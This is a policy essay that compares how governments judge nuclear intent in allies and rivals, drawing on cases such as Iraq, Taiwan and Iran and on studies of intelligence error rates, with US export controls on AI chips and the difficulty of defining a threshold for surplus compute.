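Sceptics of arms control think openness is mostly a result of good relations. The strategist Colin Gray argued that states can agree on arms control only when they are friendly enough to have little need of it. NIPP (2026), a hawkish American research institute, cites Gray and doubts that hostile governments will limit weapons they consider essential to their aims. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive.

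The history of Brazil and Argentina partly supports this view. Before they created a joint inspectorate in 1991, both countries had replaced their military rulers, and their presidents had visited each other's enrichment plants. But those visits were also a form of openness, so trust and openness probably grew together.

The 2015 deal is harder for the sceptics to explain, since Iran and the United States were enemies when they agreed to it and remained so. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* offers another possible explanation. According to New Books Network's summary, political change inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can create enough uncertainty for rivals to try an agreement. Iran elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, in 2013, and serious negotiations followed within months. But a later change of leader can undo an agreement reached this way, and this one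 lost American support after Trump replaced Obama.

Iran's openness continued for a time after relations worsened. Inspectors kept their Additional Protocol rights for almost three years after the American withdrawal, and for a year after American forces killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. Iran did keep them out of two suspect sites for part of that year. Its parliament voted to end this access in December 2020, days after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a scientist Western officials regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. Iran blamed Israel for the killing.

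## How often have judgments of nuclear intent been wrong?

Governments use intelligence to fill the gaps that inspectors leave. If friendship distorts analysts' judgment, they should wrongly accuse rivals more often than friends and miss more secret programmes among friends. Declassified American estimates and the inquiries into the worst intelligence failures allow a partial test of this.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

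At the start of 2001, American intelligence agencies agreed that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons but had not restarted his programme. Then, as The New York Times reported, they learned of an Iraqi plan to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong. The tubes could serve as centrifuge rotors or as the bodies of 81-millimetre rockets.

The CIA decided that the tubes Iraq was seeking were for centrifuges. Army specialists in conventional weapons encouraged this view because they thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were more likely to be for rockets, and so did the IAEA. In October 2002 most agencies still concluded with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and called its pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence". Energy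 Department analysts didn't accept the tubes as evidence but agreed with the conclusion for other reasons, including reports of uranium purchases in Africa that turned out to be based on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the tube evidence and the conclusion. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its enrichment work in 1991 and had most probably wanted the tubes for rockets.

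In its *Case Study*, the WMD Commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, traced much of the error to the question analysts asked. The agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts took that as a sign that Iraq meant to use them in one. In terms of Bayes' rule, they considered only how likely the purchase was if Iraq had a secret programme. But Iraq made rockets whether or not it had such a programme, and in 1996 it had told inspectors about rockets that used tubes of the same size and alloy.

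Suppose Iraq's rocket makers had a 50% chance of placing such an order, and a secret centrifuge programme would have had an independent 10% chance of placing one. The order is then 55% likely with a secret programme and 50% likely without one, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. An observer who initially put the probability of a secret programme at 40% should have raised it to about 42%.

The WMD Commission considered it reasonable for analysts to suspect a government that had deceived inspectors before, but faulted them for turning that suspicion into a presumption, to the point of requiring evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called that a likely cover story. The commission also criticised the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. The Senate Intelligence Committee had already found in 2004 that the main conclusions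 were overstated or unsupported, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004).

An earlier mistake in the opposite direction had strengthened the presumption. In November 1990, American analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb, and in 2002 they feared underestimating Iraq again.

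The panel found no political pressure on analysts. But FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* quotes Senator Jay Rockefeller, who chaired the Senate committee when it finished its investigation, as saying the administration had "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact" when it was unsubstantiated or even non-existent. Both could be true, because analysts could have honestly overrated the evidence and politicians could then have left out the remaining doubts.

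Analysts were less wrong about what Saddam wanted than about what he was doing. Investigators found signs that he hoped to revive the nuclear programme once sanctions ended. The analysts' assumption of hostile intent was a fair guide to his long-term aims, but it led them to treat weak evidence of current work as strong.

### An ally that wanted a bomb

Taiwan's government began planning for nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964, although the United States was bound by treaty to defend the island. In 1967 the defence ministry's research institute proposed a programme with a heavy-water reactor and a plant to separate plutonium. A scientific adviser to President Chiang Kai-shek argued against it, but much of the work went ahead under a nominally civilian body, the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. Taiwan bought a research reactor of the type South Korea also sought from Canada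 and started it in 1973. The United States blocked Taiwan from buying a reprocessing plant from West Germany, so Taiwanese scientists worked on a small laboratory of their own.

American analysts recognised the purpose of Taiwan's programme fairly early. In 1974 they judged that Taiwan was running it with a weapons option clearly in mind and could make a device in about five years. In 1976, after reports of secret reprocessing, Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised to stop such work, and American officials then made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory.

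Taiwan resumed work towards a weapons option in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, was passing information to the CIA, which brought him to the United States in January 1988. Under American pressure, Taiwan's new president, Lee Teng-hui, then agreed to shut the reactor permanently and abandon a new facility where scientists could have separated plutonium.

Taiwan's alliance with the United States was poor evidence of its nuclear intentions, because its leaders doubted that the Americans would protect them. South Korea's leaders had similar doubts when they began their own secret programme, and Brazil's armed forces ran another while Brazil belonged to a defence pact with the United States. The alliance did help American analysts learn about Taiwan's work by giving them contacts inside the programme. It also gave their government leverage to end the programme, although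 that took fourteen years from the 1974 estimate.

American officials did worse with Israel, a friendly state without a treaty. They established only in 1960, well after construction had begun, that Israel was building a large reactor at Dimona. A government post-mortem in January 1961 examined why they had been so slow.

### Changing a judgment about Iran

In 2005 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They reversed part of that judgment in an estimate whose main findings the government published in December 2007. They now concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the work by mid-2007. They also thought that Iran was at least keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons.

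The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran counted weapon design and secret enrichment as the weapons programme, but left out the declared plant at Natanz. Critics objected that enrichment is the hardest part of making a bomb, and that Iran was still learning to do it in the open. Their complaint about emphasis was reasonable, but it did not show that the estimate was wrong to find that Iran had halted the programme in 2003. The IAEA reached a similar conclusion in 2015.

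Analysts revised a judgment in an adversary's favour even though relations between Washington and Tehran had not improved and the finding weakened the Bush administration's case for more pressure. Their recent embarrassment over Iraq may have made them more cautious, so the revision is not clear proof of open-mindedness.

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told senators that US intelligence agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. In June President Trump said that he didn't care what she had said and that Iran had been very close to having a bomb, and days later he ordered the bombing of Iran. Trump might have justified the attack by Iran's capacity and the harm a bomb would do, but not by his own agencies' judgment of Iran's intent. The February 2026 attack is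 a poorer test of such judgments because it was also meant to bring down Iran's government.

### Counting the errors

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often analysts err, so political scientists have tried to score many estimates at once. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published a much-cited attempt, *Misestimation*, in 2014. An earlier conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concludes that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or judged them correctly, mainly for policy-related reasons. Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery, *Weapons grade*, gives the number of overestimates as nine.

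American officials were right to suspect in 2002 that North Korea was working on uranium enrichment, though they may have exaggerated its progress. Their warnings grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations with North Korea worsened. Montgomery cited this as an example of policy distorting analysis, and he thought the evidence for a developed programme was dubious. But in November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, the former Los Alamos director, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges.

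In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored nearly 200 American judgments about whether particular countries were seeking nuclear weapons or would do so. The judgments came from estimates written between 1957 and 1966, and close to 80% were correct. The counts below are calculated from percentages in the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

| Estimates from | Expected a weapons effort: right | Expected a weapons effort: wrong | Expected none: right | Expected none: wrong |
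|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1957–58** | 14 | 18 | 7 | 4 |
| **1960–66** | 43 | 8 | 92 | 13 |

In the 1950s most errors were false alarms, but in the 1960s misses were more common. Analysts also became better at judging when they could be certain. Only 43% of the judgments they treated as certain in 1957–58 proved correct, compared with 94% from 1960 to 1966. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from the early failures. New spy satellites do not explain it well, because estimates of allies' nuclear programmes improved even though the satellites were not photographing them.

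Alex Bollfrass used British, American and German archives and reached a more favourable verdict. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, he wrote that British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. He treated Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Montgomery and Mount studied only states thought to have tried for a bomb and asked how well the United States had judged their progress. Miller scored judgments of intent, including many about countries that never tried. An analyst who correctly says year after year that Norway does not want a bomb improves the score in Miller's study but has no effect on Montgomery and Mount's results.

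*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a later article by Bollfrass, describes a mostly accurate record with some serious misses. American and British analysts generally understood that India was keeping a weapons option open, but they gave no warning of its 1974 test. They had assumed that India would not use a foreign reactor, supplied for peaceful purposes, to make a nuclear explosive. British analysts also missed the secret enrichment plant that Argentina began in 1978. Argentina announced the plant in 1983, yet West German intelligence did not mention it in a 1985 assessment, even though it knew Argentina's industry well because German companies had helped build it. Bollfrass found that more information helped analysts describe a country's equipment but did not reliably help them judge its intentions.

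### Friends in the record

The early false alarms were mostly about friendly countries. American analysts wrongly attributed nuclear weapons intent to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each in the 1950s. Sweden was neutral but friendly, and the other six were treaty allies. Analysts at the time relied heavily on technical ability as a sign of intent, so advanced industrial countries looked dangerous whatever their politics.

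The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* also compares allies and adversaries with other states, after adjusting for features such as regime type and recent military disputes. False alarms were about nine percentage points more common for both groups than for other states. The result for allies fell just short of statistical significance, and the one for adversaries could easily be chance. Analysts were about 25 points less likely to miss an adversary's weapons effort than another state's, but roughly half the judgments about adversaries concerned China. Allies showed no clear difference in misses. If trust had distorted the estimates, allies should have had fewer false alarms and more misses.

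A more recent study suggests how bias might still enter. Jeffrey Friedman tested about 2,000 national security officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) and found their intuitions overwhelmingly overconfident. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), he asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should have added up to 100% but came to more. Officials tended to confirm whichever possibility they were asked about. If a government asks whether a rival is seeking a bomb but whether an ally's programme is peaceful, the same habit would raise suspicion of the rival and lower suspicion of the ally.

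### What the record leaves out

A correct warning can look like a false alarm if it leads someone to stop the programme. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argues that American pressure thwarted West Germany's nuclear ambitions. If he is right, some of the early suspicion was better founded than the scores indicate. This problem probably affects judgments about allies most, because Washington had more leverage over them. Bombing creates a similar problem for judgments about adversaries, since nobody can now observe what Iran would have done if Israel and the United States had not bombed its plants.

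Miller also left out about a fifth of the judgments he found, because words such as "could" and "might" made them impossible to score. Governments have released few recent estimates, so the best data cover a period before the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. They are weak evidence of how analysts judge Iran or South Korea today.

Counting all errors equally also hides how much their consequences differ. When analysts overestimated the Netherlands' interest in a bomb, the United States did not attack it, but a similar mistake about Iraq helped lead to an invasion.

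### Does trust explain the errors?

A state's relations with the United States still help somewhat to predict its intent. By a rough count, the United States has had about sixty treaty allies since 1945, six of which had weapons programmes while allied: Britain, France, Pakistan, South Korea, Taiwan and, less certainly, Brazil. It has had perhaps twenty adversaries, seven of which had programmes: the Soviet Union, China, North Korea, Iraq, Iran, Libya and, very probably, Syria. On these figures, an adversary's odds of seeking a bomb were about five times an ally's. The ratio rises to about ten if we leave out the Soviet Union's seven European satellites, which Moscow would hardly have allowed to build one. An observer can therefore reasonably start out more suspicious of an adversary than of an ally, but the ratio of 21 in the earlier worked example would need evidence beyond the relationship.

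American analysts have not consistently erred in favor of allies, and they have often underestimated adversaries. In the 1940s they thought 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides* describes a similar timing error before North Korea's first successful hydrogen bomb test in 2017. Iraq in 2002 fits the pattern of excessive suspicion of an enemy, but the wrong judgments about Canada and Belgium do not. The record gives more support to the claim that governments act more harshly on doubtful evidence about enemies than to the claim that their analysts regularly see bombs in enemy states and overlook them in friendly ones.

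## How do governments treat AI compute held by allies and by rivals?

American rules on AI chips depend heavily on who will use them. A Japanese company can buy thousands of Nvidia's best chips without a licence, while a data centre in Malaysia needs American permission to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company. This resembles the different treatment of Japan's plutonium and Iran's uranium. But while Washington worried that Iran, South Korea and Brazil might each build their own bomb, it mostly worries that chips will end up serving China. For most countries, it is therefore not judging the holder's own intentions.

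### Who has the compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips are. These records capture most of the supply because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacture. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

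Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Analysts usually measure compute in "H100-equivalents", which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. If the estimate for the other two-thirds is right, China's total could be anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents, depending on how much was smuggled.

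Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and both methods count those chips as someone else's. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that puts this rented compute at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026. The same report forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it did so before the United States restricted the practice in November.

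The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because little is public about Chinese computing, but no plausible correction would close the gap with the United States. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Epoch AI's figures for each country's share of compute imply about seven to one. China's plentiful electricity could help it narrow the gap (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*), but for now its data centres are short of good chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

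Satellite images can show how big a data centre is, but not what its computers are doing or whether it is bigger than its owner needs. An inspector can work out how much fuel a power station burns in a year and compare that with a stock of uranium. Nobody can do the same for compute, because companies keep finding uses for more of it. The amount the world adds each quarter is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It is therefore possible to say that the United States has far more compute than China, but much harder to say that either has a surplus in the sense that Japan has a surplus of plutonium.

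### Three tiers of countries

The AI diffusion rule was the most systematic American attempt to sort holders of compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued it in January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule divided countries into three groups.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
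|---|---|---|
| **Top** | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan | Almost no limit on imports |
| **Middle** | Most of the world, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, and more for companies that won special approval |
| **Bottom** | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |

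In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that the earlier rules had already sorted many countries into similar tiers in practice. Some got no chips, and others, such as the Emirates, needed a licence for each purchase. The new rule assigned every country to a tier.

BIS said it wanted to keep advanced AI "out of the hands of malicious actors" while supplying those who accepted safeguards, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. This rationale relied on a belief about the bottom tier's intentions and on leverage over the middle tier, whose companies could get more chips by accepting security conditions. The tiers didn't simply follow alliances, since Poland, a treaty ally, was in the middle tier and neutral Ireland was in the top one. South Korea had wanted equal treatment with Japan in nuclear technology for decades,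 and for AI chips the two were in the same tier.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). BIS argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration could hold both objections without trusting those countries more. In the earlier comparison of harm with the drawbacks of acting, it had decided that the drawbacks were too great.

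### Chips for the Gulf

Two days after dropping the diffusion rule, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced a five-gigawatt AI campus there. The United Arab Emirates promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent the diversion of American technology, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Measured by peak speed, each allowance equals roughly 80,000 H100 chips, more than the diffusion rule would normally have let either country import over about three years.

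Officials defend the Gulf approvals mainly by saying that the chips will not be diverted to China. The Emirati company G42 had once worked closely with Chinese suppliers, and it agreed to remove Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. It depends on Nvidia for its next generation of chips and on Microsoft for business, so it has a lot to lose by secretly helping China. The approvals therefore rest mostly on American leverage over the buyers, along with a large financial benefit to the United States. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is a democracy or has a mutual defence treaty with Washington.

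In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) would instead draw the line between democracies and authoritarian governments. They want democracies to build the world's AI infrastructure together, because an authoritarian government with a lead in AI could use it for repression at home and military dominance abroad. A supply contract is weak protection against such misuse. Washington can refuse the next shipment of chips but would find it hard to stop a government from misusing the ones it already has, unless an American company runs them.

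Their financial model also shows why developers like the Gulf. The United States and the Emirates rank as the two best places to build, mainly because projects there start operating sooner. Germany, where the wait is longest, ranks last. A year's delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life.

### Allies with little to tolerate

Close allies such as Japan, South Korea and most of Western Europe can again buy advanced chips for their own use without a licence. BIS says it wants the world to adopt American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". These allies have hardly any compute, so the policy is a poor parallel to American tolerance of Japan's plutonium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe seemed to have less computing power combined than a single site in Indiana that Amazon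 built for the AI company Anthropic. They found no major publicly known site operating in South Korea, Italy or Australia.

For now, lenient rules for allies are only weak evidence that Washington would accept an ally with a large independent stock of compute. South Korea may soon be a better test, since Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the country's government and companies. The survey experiments on hypothetical nuclear programmes don't provide the missing evidence, because a data centre, unlike a nuclear programme, doesn't lead to a single recognisable weapon.

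### Selling to a rival

The United States imposed its first broad controls on China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said at the time that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to abuse human rights. In 2023 BIS extended a presumption of denial to Macau and all 22 countries under an American arms embargo. It also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in one of these places, wherever the chips were going (*More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). After the diffusion rule lapsed, some companies wondered whether the licence requirement still covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

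Under a presumption of refusal, the official starts with a very strong expectation of saying no, based on the country rather than the company. An applicant's good record can in principle overcome that presumption.

The Trump administration then relaxed this restriction for some chips. A January 2026 rule let companies apply to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which was no longer Nvidia's best chip. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), applicants must not divert factory capacity from American customers, and may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as they ship to users in the United States. They must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer must screen its customers, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

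Most of these conditions have little to do with whether the buyer is peaceful. The volume limit preserves the American lead, which reduces the harm Chinese compute could do, and the supply condition protects American customers. Officials had also talked openly about leverage. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Trump announced that the government would take a 25% share of H200 sales. The administration would not have allowed the sales in return for that share if it had been sure that the chips would go into weapons and that the harm would be large.

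Beijing was the more reluctant party. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. That is nearly as many as Epoch AI's central estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each.

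### Renting chips abroad

Chinese firms could rent American chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet, and the export rules did not clearly prohibit this. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 blocks most of this access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop anyone getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The BIS interim final rule on remote access to GPUs requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country on the embargo list. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the limit as 12 million in total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number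 of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. Linked data centres that share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large customer between several buildings. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The official reason for the rule is enforcement, which assumes the older belief about China is correct. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products to show people, but otherwise does little to separate a Chinese company's peaceful work from its military work. It may also reduce what Washington can learn. ChinaTalk argued that the American government cannot know how China uses compute unless data centres identify their customers. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia leaves records with an operator that Washington can pressure, and the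 operator can cut the company off the same day. If the company moves its work to Huawei chips in China, outsiders will see less of that work, although the company will also be able to do less.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. There is published evidence of diversion through Malaysia. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs services often disagree about where goods come from, which may explain part of this large gap.

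Thailand is on the list despite being a treaty ally of the United States. Brazil's inclusion is more surprising, given how patient Washington was about its centrifuges. The quarrel over tariffs and ambassadors may have made officials less concerned about offending Brazil. A more direct explanation is that TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, announced a very large data centre in the state of Ceará in 2025. The exemption for American operators fits that explanation better, since officials seem worried about who will use the machines in Brazil rather than what Brazil's government wants.

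BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The Treasury has led trade talks with China, so officials may have had bargaining in mind as well as security. The administration had bargained with export controls before. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that extended its trade blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies. In exchange, Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*).

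### Consent rights for chips and for plutonium

American nuclear agreements contain closely similar conditions, which also let the supplier keep some control over what it has already sold. Washington's consent rights over Japan's spent fuel extend to the plutonium separated from it. Similarly, the November rule covers American chips inside servers that another country built, and it applies again if a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers.

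| | Nuclear consent rights | Chip export conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal form** | An agreement between two governments, reviewed by Congress | An American regulation or licence |
| **Stability** | Often thirty years or more | Major changes in January 2025, May 2025, January 2026 and November 2026 |
| **Who checks** | IAEA inspectors, under a safeguards agreement | Exporters, data-centre operators and American officials |
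| **Yardstick** | Significant quantity, roughly one weapon | Processing performance, with no link to a particular weapon |
| **If supply stops** | Reactors eventually run out of fuel | Existing chips keep working but fall behind newer ones |

The comparison between nuclear capacity and AI compute is weakest on location. Japan can't use its plutonium in Britain until someone ships it home, but a company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia almost as easily as one nearby. An analyst who counts chips by country will therefore misjudge what each government or company can do with them, an error with no nuclear equivalent.

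Chips are also much harder to track than Japan's plutonium, and consent rights are less useful when the supplier can't find what it sold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. American officials are still debating whether to require chips that can reveal their location.

How long the rules last also matters. Japan could plan around thirty years of consent, but a Gulf state that accepts American security terms today has seen four policy changes in under two years, so it has good reason to keep another supplier as an option.

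### How it looks from Beijing

Chinese officials have publicly complained much more about American restrictions than about American data centres. They usually accuse Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back China's development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told an AI conference in Shanghai that the technology risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and mentioned the shortage of chips as one obstacle. Li was objecting to unequal access, not accusing the United States of building data centres for war.

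The Chinese government has been more openly suspicious of the chips. A few days after Li's speech, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips, a weaker model made for China, contained a "backdoor" for tracking or disabling them. Nvidia said they did not, but members of Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, so the concern had some basis. Such a feature would reassure Washington about chips in China, but it would also give Beijing a reason not to buy them. This helps explain the H200s in Hong Kong, though the government also wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. Iran and Brazil used similar reasoning when they decided to enrich their own uranium instead of relying on foreign suppliers.

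Chinese military planners' private views of American compute are harder to know, but they would not need much prejudice to be alarmed by it. The United States has seven to nine times as much as China. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so the link between commercial AI and the American military is public record. Parrack, who is trying to reassure Americans that they can safely slow down, writes that more compute could run more AI workers in the economy "and, if needed, the military". BIS now calls the chips "super intelligence" technology. If a Chinese agency and Chinese researchers wrote like this about a stock of chips nine times the size of America's, an American analyst would probably treat it as a warning.

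That doesn't mean the two governments' intentions are equally good or bad. A planner in either capital who looks only at size and military contracts would reach the same conclusion about the other side, because most of that evidence would exist whether or not the other side planned an attack. Planners may also worry about the other side's data centres for practical reasons. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that adversaries will take more interest in such sites as a way to harm a rival.

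The two sides differ more clearly in leverage. Washington can restrict China's supply of the best chips and, since November, its access to many such chips abroad. Beijing has no comparable control over American data centres, but it can hold back rare earths, and in 2025 that was enough to get an American rule suspended. Epoch AI estimates that China is still 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in semiconductor supply. A more exposed government has more reason to build a reserve of chips, but a larger Chinese reserve would look to Washington like preparation for a conflict.

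## Could surplus AI compute be judged by one test for allies and rivals?

Governments that disagree about Japan's plutonium or Iran's uranium can start from the same inspection figures, and they know roughly how much of each is needed for a bomb. They have no comparable figures or threshold for AI compute, so an American official who wanted to judge data centres in Osaka and Shanghai by the same standard would have to develop that standard first.

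### What the nuclear test relies on

| | Nuclear material | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited act** | Making a nuclear weapon | None agreed |
| **Yardstick** | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Proposed limits that differ a thousandfold |
| **Civilian need** | The fuel that reactors burn in a year | Whatever customers and researchers can find a use for |
| **Inspectorate** | The IAEA | None |
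| **Location** | Stays where inspectors counted it until someone moves it | Users can work from another country and copy the product in minutes |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "manufacture", but a finished bomb would plainly violate it. No treaty bans any kind of AI model. The nearest thing to a shared rule between the two largest holders of AI compute is a November 2026 agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement sets no limit on compute, and nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether an officer approves what its models recommend.

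The lack of an agreed limit matters just as much. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which limit the computation used to train a model. Those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a thousandfold difference. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would reach the lowest limit in about a month, but reaching the highest in the same time would take a million chips. At that speed, the 80,000 or so H100-equivalents that the United States has let a Saudi company buy could reach the lowest limit in nine hours and the highest in about a year. Whether that purchase is alarming therefore depends on which proposal the observer prefers.

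Any limit on compute would also have to keep falling, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, will still be about one weapon's worth in ten years.

The IAEA's full inspections apply to states that have renounced nuclear weapons. As nuclear-armed states, the United States and China have never had to accept those inspections, and they have made no comparable pledge about AI. An AI inspectorate for the two countries would resemble arms control between Cold War rivals more than the IAEA's work in Japan.

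Computation also leaves little physical evidence, whereas uranium work can leave particles that inspectors find years later, as at Turquzabad. Inspectors could not distinguish a chip used to train a forbidden model last year from any other chip unless someone had recorded its use at the time.

### How little unexplained compute reveals

Bayes' rule shows how these gaps affect a judgment. Suppose an observer sees that a holder has more compute than it has explained, and wants to know whether the holder is secretly using compute for something an agreement would forbid. Suppose also that 90% of violators and 70% of innocent holders would have unexplained compute. Both figures are invented, but the second is plausible because companies buy chips ahead of demand, keep some free for busy periods and hide their projects from competitors. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3.

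| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Friend, starting at 2% | Rival, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unexplained compute** | 1.3 | 2.6% | 36% |
| **Nuclear surplus** | 3 | 6% | 56% |
| **Large stock of 60% enriched uranium with no civilian use** | 50 | 51% | 96% |

A uranium stock like Iran's can make observers suspect even a friendly state. Unexplained compute barely changes what they already believe about an ally or a rival.

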